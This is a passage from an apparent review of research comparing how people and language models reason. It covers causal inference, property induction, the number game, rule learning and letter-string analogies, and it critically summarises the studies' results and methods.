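Everyday reasoning also involves working out what causes what. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this with the short stories described earlier. The best models scored higher than people, but the weaker Gemma-4-12b gave the answers most similar to people's.

People and models make some of the same odd mistakes. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both often still say warmer. In a follow-up, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

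I would hesitate to call all of these failures of reasoning.

Someone who mentions both a stew and a stove probably means that the stew will be heated, so "warmer" may be a sensible pragmatic inference. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. But some of the problems are clear. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. People got 58% of such compass problems right when the problems were about nearby objects, and 64% when they were about distant places such as Chicago.

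Someone applying a general understanding of compass directions should find both versions equally easy. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where we seldom think about north and south, while Chicago brings to mind a map.

Models had trouble with many of the same problems as people. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between Gemma-4-12b's performance and people's accuracy was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Even DeepSeek-R1, which made far fewer mistakes, tended to write longer reasoning on the problems people found hard.

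To find out what produces the human-like answers, Studdiford and Lupyan looked at attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from one part of a text to another. They wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed a detail that matters to the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and three changed only an irrelevant detail, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". They then ran the model on the original problem but replaced one head's output with its output on one of the variants. A head was sensitive to structure if its output from the "south" variant shifted the answer more than its output from the "mountain" variant did, and sensitive to content if the reverse was true.

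Finally, they switched off increasing numbers of each kind of head and compared the model's answers with people's. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly made the answers less human-like. Switching off structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same held on average across the 15 open models whose answers best matched people's.

Like Bertolazzi and colleagues' intervention on syllogisms, removing the content-sensitive heads reveals more about the models than matching scores would. But these heads tend to sit in earlier layers, and later layers build on what earlier ones produce. Removing them may therefore do more general damage than removing the randomly chosen heads, which were not matched for depth. Accuracy also fell more when the content-sensitive heads were removed, which fits either interpretation.

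### Is pattern matching the opposite of reasoning?

Many cognitive scientists think that people reason with world models, which are internal representations of how the world is structured and what causes what. A person with such a model of space knows that if one thing is north of another, the second is south of the first, whatever the things are. Language models often solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same structure, as they do with altered riddles. On this view, this inconsistency shows that language models are only matching patterns, for example linking "glass" with "break" because the words often occur together.

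Studdiford and Lupyan reply that people fail the same test, so if getting the coffee right and the stew wrong proves that a model isn't really reasoning, it proves the same about people. They think that both people and models mostly handle everyday problems by matching the whole situation, details included, to patterns they have already learned. They say this usually works well because the details usually matter in everyday life.

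A defender of world models can answer that people have the abstract knowledge but don't always apply it, for lack of time, memory or attention. The repeated errors on the retest are evidence against momentary lapses, but they don't show that the knowledge is missing. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that someone who gets the painting problem wrong can see the mistake on reflection. They also found structure-sensitive heads in the models. Their results support the claim that everyday reasoning depends heavily on content, but don't settle how much abstract knowledge people and models have but don't always apply.

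Part of the disagreement is about how much pattern matching can do. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the meaningful words in texts with nonsense and asked models to translate the result into English. One model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a garbled sports report on the day the report was published, so the model can't have seen it in training. It correctly identified the sport as American football and translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards. However, it named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth".

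Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. Their examples show that it can go well beyond retrieving stored text. But the examples are few, come without a success rate, and are evidence about models rather than people.

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) argues that models often match or beat people at language tasks but process language quite differently. His clearest example is ratings of how natural a sentence sounds. When people read a passage before rating a sentence, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, so bad sentences score higher and good ones lower. When they see a picture first, this shift nearly disappears. Models' ratings agree closely with people's overall, but they also shift towards the middle after a picture. Lappin thinks this is because people can set the picture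 aside, while a model keeps it as part of the context.

Grammar is another example. In "The students enrolled in the program in the Department submit a final project", the verb must agree with "students", not the nearer nouns. People find this harder as more nouns intervene, because their memory is limited. A language model can access everything in its context, which may be why models given a few examples did so well on the deeply nested sentences mentioned earlier. Equal scores on easy sentences would not reveal this difference.

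These examples show that similar performance need not mean similar processing, but they concern language more than reasoning. Lappin's evidence about reasoning is weaker. He cites experiments in which BERT, a language model from 2018, scored suspiciously well on tests of inference even after training on meaningless sentences, which suggests that it relied on superficial cues. His other evidence on inference and planning comes from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and the planning study tested no people. He concludes that models are "neither stochastic parrots nor agents of general intelligence" and rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition. That may describe those models fairly, but it can't tell us how the systems of late 2026 reason.

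Lappin's view and Studdiford and Lupyan's can both be right, since a model may resemble people in its everyday inferences about things like soup and stoves but not in how it handles grammar. Models that do better than people are the hardest cases for either view. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 avoid many of the mistakes that people make when irrelevant details change, as one would expect of a system with a good abstract model of the world. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect instead that these models have learned, perhaps in the later stages of training, to form abstractions that suit each task. They could not test this because they had no access to the internal workings of their best-performing models.

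## Do models generalise from examples as people do?

Someone who learns that robins have a certain bone will probably expect sparrows to have it too, though nothing guarantees that they do. This is an example of property induction, in which people learn that some categories have a property and judge whether others share it. In rule learning, the other kind of induction covered here, people see examples and work out the rule behind them.

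GPT-4 did roughly as well as people on much of both. But it sometimes failed to use the information conveyed by the choice of examples, and it could produce a good rule and then misapply it.

### From robins to birds

Researchers usually ask about a property that people know nothing about, such as having sesamoid bones, so that the answer has to depend on the categories. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) tested eleven patterns that psychologists had described in 1990. In each pattern, one argument should seem stronger than another. The table shows six of the patterns, with "robins → birds" meaning the inference that all birds have the property because robins do.

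| Pattern | Stronger argument | Weaker argument | Found in people? | Found in GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robins, blue jays → sparrows | robins, blue jays → geese | yes | yes |
| Typicality | robins → birds | penguins → birds | yes | yes |
| Narrower conclusion | blue jays, falcons → birds | blue jays, falcons → animals | yes | yes |
| More examples | sparrows, eagles, hawks → birds | sparrows, eagles → birds | yes | yes |
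| Diverse examples | hippos, hamsters → mammals | hippos, rhinos → mammals | no | in two of three domains |
| An extra example that weakens the case | flies → bees | flies, orangutans → bees | in two of three domains | no, the reverse |

Han and colleagues wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which argument in each pair was stronger. GPT-3.5 did badly and often seemed to respond to superficial features, such as which argument came first.

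GPT-4 differs most clearly from people in the last row. If flies have a property, bees may have it too, because it may be something that insects share. Learning that orangutans also have it suggests that it has nothing to do with being an insect, which weakens the argument that bees have it. GPT-4 preferred the argument with the extra example in all three domains, often explaining that more examples make a conclusion stronger. That is usually true, but not when the new example undermines the best reason for the conclusion.

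GPT-4 missed this pattern even though it probably had two advantages. Han and colleagues tried four prompts and reported the one that worked best, and they think GPT-4's training text probably included the 1990 paper.

The people didn't show all the expected patterns either. They had no preference for diverse examples, contrary to the 1990 results, perhaps because they saw so many different categories during the experiment. Han and colleagues also point out that a model that differs from people may be reasoning better than they do. One of the eleven patterns is a fallacy, in which people find "robins → birds" more convincing than "robins → ostriches". The first argument can't be stronger, because if all birds have the property, then ostriches do too.

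In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100. Han and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the similarity-coverage model, a formula psychologists designed for such judgments. It combines how similar the conclusion is to the closest example with how well the examples cover the smallest category that contains everything mentioned. Adding orangutans to an argument about flies widens that category from insects to animals, and two examples cover animals poorly.

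GPT-4 predicted people's ratings nearly as well as the formula did when the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle. When the argument went from one mammal to all mammals, its ratings did not correlate with people's. GPT-3.5 did better on these general conclusions. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's later training on human feedback made it less likely to go beyond established facts, but they did not test this.

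### What four numbers can reveal

Suppose a computer program produces whole numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule, and its first four are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people would guess powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits all four. Psychologists call this task the number game, and a Bayesian account explains why people prefer powers of two.

On this account, a learner considers many possible rules and gives each a prior probability, which is how plausible the rule seems before any examples. After *n* examples, the weight of a rule *h* that fits them all is proportional to

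P(*h*) × (1/|*h*|)<sup>*n*</sup>

where P(*h*) is the prior and |*h*| is how many numbers obey the rule. A rule that any example breaks gets zero.

There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64. If the program picks at random from the numbers that obey its rule, it has a 1 in 50 chance of producing 16 under "even numbers" and a 1 in 6 chance under "powers of two". The first example therefore favours powers of two by a factor of 50/6, or about 8. Each further example multiplies the advantage by the same amount, so after four examples it is (50/6)<sup>4</sup>, or about 4,800. Someone who had thought "even numbers" a hundred times more plausible at the start would now favour powers of two by about 48 to 1.

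The priors matter because size alone would favour absurdly narrow rules. The rule "2, 8, 16 or 64" covers only four numbers and "powers of two" covers six, so size favours the narrower rule by a factor of (6/4)<sup>4</sup>, or about 5. People avoid the narrower rule because it seems arbitrary, which in this account means its prior is very low.

The learner estimates the probability that the program will also produce 12 by adding up the weights of all the rules that include 12 and dividing by the total weight of all the rules. If the only candidates were "even numbers" and "powers of two", with equal priors, this probability would be about 11% after the learner saw only 16, and 0.02% after it saw all four numbers. The version in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) also includes every interval, such as 20 to 30, so it can generalise to nearby numbers as well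 as to numbers that fit a rule.

The factor of 4,800 depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked the four numbers without knowing the rule, and the program had only confirmed that they obeyed it, the rule would not have influenced which numbers came up. The examples would then give no reason to favour a rule just because fewer numbers obey it.

People seem to make similar assumptions in property induction. Han and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions only tigers and lions to show that all mammals have a property. A helpful speaker would have chosen more varied mammals, so the choice suggests that only big cats have the property.

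Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested whether models notice such coincidences. They compared number-game answers from 606 people with those of five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. When the models had to answer yes or no straight away, there was no strong evidence that extra examples pushed them towards the narrowest rule. After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, people favoured "numbers ending in 3" over "odd numbers", as the Bayesian account predicts, but GPT-4o did not.

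The effect began to appear when the prompt either included worked examples that justified each answer by naming a rule, or listed the properties of each number, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. With the list, GPT-4o matched people almost perfectly on the number game. Without this help, models that knew more about the numbers were not more sensitive to coincidences, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain the original failure. GPT-4o could evidently use the size of a rule, but didn't unprompted. But the list also made the task easier, because finding candidate rules is a large part of it.

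Padmanabhan and colleagues tested no reasoning models, but these usually write out candidate rules without being told to, so they may well show the effect too. Extra reasoning may not be enough for harder problems. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) used artificial problems in which a model had to find general principles that explain a set of observations. Models were very accurate when the tree of categories was shallow and one hypothesis was enough. Worked examples and reinforcement learning, which researchers developed mainly to improve deduction, helped only moderately.

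### Learning what "wudsy" means

In a standard rule-learning experiment, people see a few shapes of different sizes and colours and say which are "wudsy", an invented word. They then learn the right answers and move on to the next set. The rule for "wudsy" may concern an object's own features, such as "blue or small, but not both", or it may depend on the other objects in the set, such as "the only blue object" or "the same colour as another object".

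The best account of how people learn such rules had been a Bayesian model that builds candidate rules from logical operators its designers built in, such as "and", "or", "not" and "all". A language model starts without these operators, so if it learned the rules as people do, that would suggest that a mind needn't start with them either.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025; published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026), Loo, Pavlick and Feiman gave ten models a text version of the experiment. The study covered 112 rules, each with 25 sets of objects, and used results from an earlier experiment in which about 22 people attempted each rule. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4 and Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google.

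On the 34 rules about an object's own features, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the objects in the last quarter of the experiment correctly, Gemma-7B 96.9% and people 93.2%. On the 78 rules that depend on other objects, GPT-4 got 73.7%, Gemma-7B 78.4% and people 79.2%. But GPT-2 got 70.9% on those same rules, though it saw only 14 of the 25 sets, so a model can score in the seventies without having learned much.

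Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time before labelling the objects. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one for 44% of the simpler rules, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. GPT-4 never found an equivalent for the rules that depend on other objects, and tried to describe them by listing features instead. When the rule was "one of the smallest", for example, it listed large objects, medium triangles and small rectangles or triangles, which accounted for only 35% of the labels it had seen.

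People might do the same, since they also did worse on these rules and the Bayesian model predicted their answers less well there. But the people in the earlier experiment described their rules too vaguely for a comparison, so this is still unknown.

A learning curve gives more detail than a final score. If most people suddenly get an object wrong, it probably contradicts the rule they were using, and a model that also gets it wrong may have been using the same rule. Loo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B further on people's answers, then tested it on sets of objects it had not seen. The model explained 84.8% of the variation in how many people called each object wudsy, more than the Bayesian model did. When trained on the correct answers instead, it was more accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation.

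The Bayesian model had also been fitted to people's answers, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the extra training adjusted about 2% of Gemma-7B's parameters, or over a hundred million numbers, so it could be fitted to those answers far more flexibly than the Bayesian model.

Loo and colleagues repeated the training without 20 of the rules to check that the model had not just learned habits specific to each rule. It predicted people's answers to those 20 rules about as well as before. However, the training didn't help with two rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea that appeared in none of the 112 rules. The tuned model also never learned "same colour as another object", which people did learn.

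These results show that a network without built-in logic can be trained to predict human learning closely, including many of people's mistakes. They are weaker evidence that language models learn like people by default. In an earlier study, GPT-4 without such training explained only about 42% of the variation.

### Stating a rule and applying it

When GPT-4 stated a rule for the made-up word "wudsy", about 96% of the labels it then gave followed that rule. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), however, found that GPT-4 was much worse at following its own rules.

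One of the four tasks, MiniSCAN, uses a small invented language. "Siun" might mean BLUE and "mcneilt" might mean saying the previous thing three times, so "siun mcneilt" would mean BLUE BLUE BLUE. GPT-4 saw 14 phrases with their translations and proposed several sets of grammar rules. A program checked each set against the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one, for up to three rounds. Then either the program or GPT-4 applied the final rules to ten new phrases. The other three tasks were to work out which objects switch on a light, how a list of numbers changes, and how a small coloured grid changes.

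| Task | New items right: program / GPT-4 | All of a problem's new items right: program / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented language | 93% / 68% | 85% / 0% |
| Objects and light | 83% / 78% | 59% / 47% |
| Number lists | 71% / 66% | 61% / 50% |
| Coloured grids | 19% / 11% | 15% / 5% |

Despite the drop from 85% to 0%, GPT-4 still translated 68% of the phrases correctly using its own grammar. People in an earlier experiment averaged about 80% on a similar task. With 68% accuracy per phrase, GPT-4 would get all ten phrases right only about 2% of the time if its mistakes were independent. It could apply its rules, but not reliably. The rules were good enough for 93%, so it lost 25 points in applying them. Telling it to think step by step didn't help.

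This result probably differs from the "wudsy" result because the rules take more work to apply. Deciding whether an object is "large or blue" requires checking only two features. Translating a phrase can require applying several grammar rules in the right order, each to the result of the one before, and a single mistake makes the translation wrong.

GPT-4's rules also differed from people's in style. For one puzzle, a person wrote "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it", which anyone who has played the video game Tetris will understand. GPT-4 described the same puzzle cell by cell and got it wrong. When a rule failed, GPT-4 tended to add an exception instead of starting again. In one case it changed "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if it is present; if not, remove the value 2".

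GPT-4 also did worse when some of the examples were wrong. With one attempt per problem, it solved 42% of the number-list problems when all eight examples were correct and 24% when two of them contained errors. People wrote worse rules too when an example was wrong, but the decline was generally smaller.

### Can a test separate induction from deduction?

In most tests of induction, the test-taker sees some examples and has to give the answer for a new case. Getting it right usually takes induction to find the rule and then deduction to apply it to the new case, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Finding the rule also involves some deduction, because checking a possible rule against an example means working out what the rule implies for that example.

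In *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024), Cheng, Yang and colleagues at UCLA and Amazon tried to test induction and deduction separately. They gave models sums in an unstated base, such as 76 + 76 = 174. To test induction alone, they asked the models to write a program that adds in the right base, then had a computer run it on new sums. To test deduction alone, they told the models the base and had them do the sums themselves.

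GPT-4's programs were right every time in all five bases tested. When it knew the base and had to add, it got nearly everything right in base 10 but only 55% to 82% right in the other bases. When it saw examples without being told the base and had to answer directly, it got about 26% right in bases 8, 9 and 11. Cheng and colleagues conclude that deduction is harder than induction for language models.

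That conclusion is too broad, because the induction in this test was easy. The prompt specified that only the base was unknown, and a single example can be enough to find it. In 76 + 76 = 174, the last digits add up to twelve but the answer ends in 4, so eight was carried and the base is 8. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the problem would be overwhelming if the rule could be anything. A harder rule with simpler sums could have produced the opposite result.

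The conclusion fits other models less well. Claude 3 Sonnet got 71% of base-8 sums right when given the base, but all its programs for base 8 failed. Writing a program is also a separate skill, so a model could find the rule and still fail to write a working program.

Another of their tasks was an unfair test of deduction. The model had to give the coordinates of objects in the north, south, east or west of a room. GPT-4 got only 12% right, even with the usual compass directions, but 100% after seeing eight examples. The instructions never said that the objects stood against the walls, which the expected answers assumed. The examples supplied this information, so the low score is weak evidence about deduction.

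The studies by Qiu and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Many current systems can run the programs they write, which lets them avoid some of the errors the earlier models made when applying a rule themselves. Without running programs, the open reasoning models of 2025 could still fail at long calculations, such as the base-7 multiplications described earlier, even though they were given the base and had no rule to find.

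## Can models solve unfamiliar analogies?

Solving an analogy means finding a rule and applying it, often from only one example. In 2022, three psychologists reported that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy as well as university students or better. Other researchers then changed small details of the problems, such as the order of the alphabet. The scores of GPT-3 and its successors fell sharply, while people's mostly held up. The two sides have argued ever since about whether the models did worse because they couldn't reason by analogy or only because they lacked some simpler skill that the altered problems required.

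### A letter string, step by step

Much of the argument concerns letter strings, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying analogy. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to?

To solve the analogy "*abcd* is to *abce* as *ijkl* is to what?", a solver compares the first two strings and sees that only the last letter has changed, from *d* to the next letter of the alphabet. The same change turns *ijkl* into *ijkm*. The rule "replace the last letter with *e*" also fits the example and gives *ijke*, but most people answer *ijkm*, and researchers usually count only that as correct.

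Now suppose the alphabet is shuffled so that its sixth to eleventh letters are *b f z t n j* and its last six are *p d i c s e*.

If *bfzt* changes to *bfzn*, what should *pdic* change to? Again only the last letter has changed, from *t* to *n*. In the ordinary alphabet *n* comes six places before *t*, but in the shuffled alphabet it comes directly after *t*, so the rule is the same as before. The last letter of *pdic* is *c*, and the letter after *c* in the shuffled alphabet is *s*, so the answer is *pdis*. Someone who uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake will answer *pdid*.

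In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so *bfzt* becomes *bfzj* and *pdic* becomes *pdie*. These are counterfactual tasks, like addition in base 9.

### GPT-3 and the students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with students on analogies between letter strings, word pairs and short stories, and on a new test called the digit matrix. This is a text version of Raven's matrices, a well-known reasoning test that uses patterns of shapes. In a simple digit matrix, the rows might be 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank to be filled with 6. In a harder kind, the third cell of each row contains all the digits from the first two cells.

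GPT-3 beat the students' average on every type of digit matrix, although the best student got everything right. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times the students' when it had to write the answer and 6.3 times when it chose from a list. Webb and colleagues had invented the test, so GPT-3 can't have memorised the answers. Problems with more distinct rules were harder for both GPT-3 and the students.

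GPT-3 also did better than the students on letter strings. Some of these required more than replacing a letter with the next one in the alphabet. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, *iijjkkll* should become *iijjkkmm*, and if *abc* becomes *abd*, "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". But GPT-3's advantage came mainly from the simplest problems, where the two strings differed only in their letters. People did better than GPT-3 on stories about quite different events with the same underlying structure.

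De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the original study's experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, in a replication also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replicated the results for digit matrices and stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

### A different alphabet

In 2023 Damian Hodel and Jevin West gave GPT-3 letter-string problems in a shuffled alphabet, and others with larger steps between letters. It did poorly on both. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a more systematic test with 28 alphabets made by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and two more made from non-letter symbols. They used only the simplest kind of problem, and tested 136 people and three models.

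People got 75.3% right on average, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. These averages include the ordinary alphabet, which made up about a fifth of the models' problems, and the symbol alphabets, on which the models did worst. Symbols made up 14% of the people's problems but only 2% of the models', so the gap would have been wider if both had been given the same mix.

People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse when letters changed places, and much worse again with symbols. Yet they seemed able to follow the order of the new alphabets. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came before or after a given one, its accuracy was at least 93% in every condition and 100% in most.

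Lewis and Mitchell also sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand. About 39% of people's wrong answers followed another rule that fitted the example, as *ijke* does, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models more often applied a rule that did not fit, such as adding a letter where they should have changed one.

But people are not good at every unfamiliar analogy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), a longer study, added problems in which the second string also differed in form, for example by having every letter doubled. With one such difference, people's average fell to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. People also did much worse on these problems with symbols than with letters, so the finding that they cope easily with a new alphabet applies only to simple problems.

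### Moved blanks and reordered answers

The longer study also altered the digit matrices. Webb and colleagues had always left the last cell blank, but Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random position. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4, 3 [blank] 5 and 4 5 6, the missing number is 4. Moving the blank doesn't change the rule, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's location in all nine positions, so misreading the layout doesn't explain the drop. One possible reason is that training to predict the next token involves continuing patterns far more often than filling gaps in them. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people's or models' accuracy.

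In the story problems, the solver reads one story and decides which of two others is the better analogy. In one problem, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them and is disappointed. In the first candidate, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them and is disappointed. In the second, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. Only the first candidate has the same causes and effects as the story about the mule.

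GPT-4 solved all 18 of these problems when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People got 78% right in either order, so GPT-4 was still more accurate overall, at 86%. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories so that they no longer matched the original sentence by sentence, GPT-4 fell to 72% and people to 70%. With so few stories, the difference between those two declines could easily be due to chance.

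### Was it only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a reordered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, and that language models are bad at counting. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in a shuffled alphabet, using only distances between −2 and 2, it was right 10.8% of the time. Someone who knew the range could have got about 20% by guessing.

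They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without any hint, it wrote code to find the letters' positions. In the shuffled alphabet above, changing *bfzt* to *bfzn* raises the last position by one, from 6 7 8 9 to 6 7 8 10. The same change turns *pdic*, which is 21 22 23 24, into 21 22 23 25, or *pdis*.

GPT-4 solved the analogies about as well as people when it ran code, but got only 21.7% right without it. The version that could run code got 22.5% when the researchers told it not to, so the improvement came from running code. Writing out its reasoning without code helped GPT-4 somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

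In the 2024 preprint of the reply, the results with code come from 120 problems that the researchers marked by hand. When GPT-4 declined to answer, they reran the problem until it did, which may have raised its score a little.

In their longer study, Lewis and Mitchell respond to the preprint and reject the idea that these problems require counting. They argue that solving the example requires only understanding what "next" means in the new alphabet, not knowing that *b* is the sixth letter and *p* the 21st. They had altered the problems to test that understanding. They add that code helped less with problems that don't translate as neatly into numbers, such as sorting a string or repairing one with a wrong letter.

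Webb and colleagues accept that people don't write programs to solve letter-string problems. But they argue that the purpose of analogy is to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, and that GPT-4 did this without being told to.

Millière and Rathkopf would discount a failure only if an outside factor lowers the score and is separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues have good evidence for the first condition, since GPT-4 reached human level when code did the counting. This result is hard to explain if GPT-4 could only imitate letter strings it had already seen.

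The second condition is more doubtful. Finding the relation is a large part of solving an analogy, and a solver who doesn't notice that *n* comes right after *t* hasn't found it. GPT-4 also seems to have had the knowledge it needed, since it could nearly always name the letter that follows another. It could have used this knowledge to check that *n* follows *t* without numbering anything, but apparently didn't when it had to answer at once.

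Counting can't explain all the failures either. Changing *abbcd* to *abcd* only requires noticing a repeated letter, but GPT-4 did worse than people on such problems too. Counting also can't explain why GPT-4's answers depended on which of two stories came first. GPT-4 could evidently solve many analogies it had not seen before, but its success depended much more than people's on how the researchers presented them.

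### Newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and there is little newer evidence on letter strings. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged seven to nine and four models from 2024. Each attempted five simple kinds of problem in the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented sequence of keyboard symbols.

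| Group | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Children did as well with symbols as with letters, but every model did much worse with symbols. GPT-4o scored well above the children on letters and well below them on symbols. However, the researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, which left the models no room to look up letters step by step. The results therefore show only what these models could do without writing out intermediate steps.

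No one appears to have published a test of 2026 reasoning models on reordered alphabets. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A current reasoning model would probably do far better, because it can write out each lookup or run a program.

The closest evidence comes from Raven-style matrix puzzles. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) described these puzzles to models in numbers, then made them harder by lengthening each row from three panels to ten and widening the range of values from 10 to 1,000. The table shows how often models correctly predicted the features that followed an arithmetic rule, and how often they chose the right answer to the whole puzzle.

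| Model | Arithmetic rules: original / harder | Whole puzzle: original / harder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 45% / 0.4% | 85% / 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% / 8% | 93% / 77% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning model) | 86% / 60% | 93% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 75% / 66% | 81% / 83% |

The reasoning models kept most of their accuracy on arithmetic rules, while the older models lost nearly all of theirs. The reasoning models received one prompt per puzzle, compared with 21 for GPT-4 and Llama. The older models' scores on whole puzzles fell much less than their accuracy on arithmetic rules, probably because the puzzles were multiple choice and many features followed simpler rules.

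Camposampiero and colleagues then made the information less reliable by adding up to ten irrelevant features with random values and replacing exact values with a range of possible ones, where the true value had a probability as low as 51%. Either change alone lowered the reasoning models' scores moderately. With both changes at their maximum, o3-mini solved 17% of the puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 about 23%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

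The reason the scores collapsed is unclear. The researchers suggest that the prompts became too complex, or that the models can't keep track of several uncertain quantities at once. Trouble with arithmetic rules can't be the main reason, because accuracy on those rules was still 41% and 45%, not much lower than with one of the changes alone. The study also didn't test people, who might find ten-column matrices of probabilities just as confusing.

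Newer models also do well with stories. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rank 20 stories by how closely they paralleled a given story. Stories counted as parallel if they illustrated the same proverb, and some of the others looked similar on the surface. On a scale where 1 means every parallel story ranks above all the others, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82. Two small Llama 3 models scored 0.35.

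Most of these tests present both halves of the analogy, whereas in everyday life people often have to retrieve one half from memory. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) describes this retrieval as a major challenge, because a useful comparison may look nothing like the problem. People tend to recall things that are similar on the surface, even though they prefer analogies based on deeper relations.

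*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing retrieval. Each of its 200 puzzles shows changes in a coloured grid that represent something from the real world. In one, teal cells stand for ice and red cells for hot water. Ice that touches hot water melts, and both turn into cold water, with the total number of cells unchanged. The solver sees only the colours, so thinking of melting ice helps.

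Chen and colleagues report that undergraduates solved the puzzles reliably and that a range of language models did clearly worse. However, the design favours people, because the researchers chose subjects familiar to people and, when several rules fitted the examples, counted the one most natural to humans as correct. Some of the gap may therefore come from models choosing a different rule that also fits.

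### Where analogies go wrong inside a model

Researchers have also examined the internal workings of small open models to see which step fails. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only those for which the model could recall both facts, and dropped any it could complete without the first pair. A wrong answer therefore meant that the model had failed to connect the two facts.

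They then translated the model's internal states into words to see what information these contained. The states contained facts about the individual names whether or not the model went on to answer correctly, but the relation, here "author of", was missing much more often when the answer was wrong.

Models also had difficulty applying the relation to the second pair. When the researchers took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had got right, its behaviour changed in at most 38% of cases. In up to 38% of the remaining cases, they could correct the answer by copying internal states from one position in the text to another, which helped pass information about the relation to the second pair. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to find the relation but apply it fairly easily once they have. GPT-4 had a similar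 weakness in the invented-language task described earlier, where it found good rules but applied them unreliably.

Models show the same weakness on letter-string problems even in the ordinary alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small models largely solved problems like *abc* to *abd* after seeing two examples. They did worse when the first letter had to be replaced with the one before it in the alphabet, as in *bcd* to *acd*. With two examples, a Gemma model copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time but got the new first letter right only 23.6% of the time.

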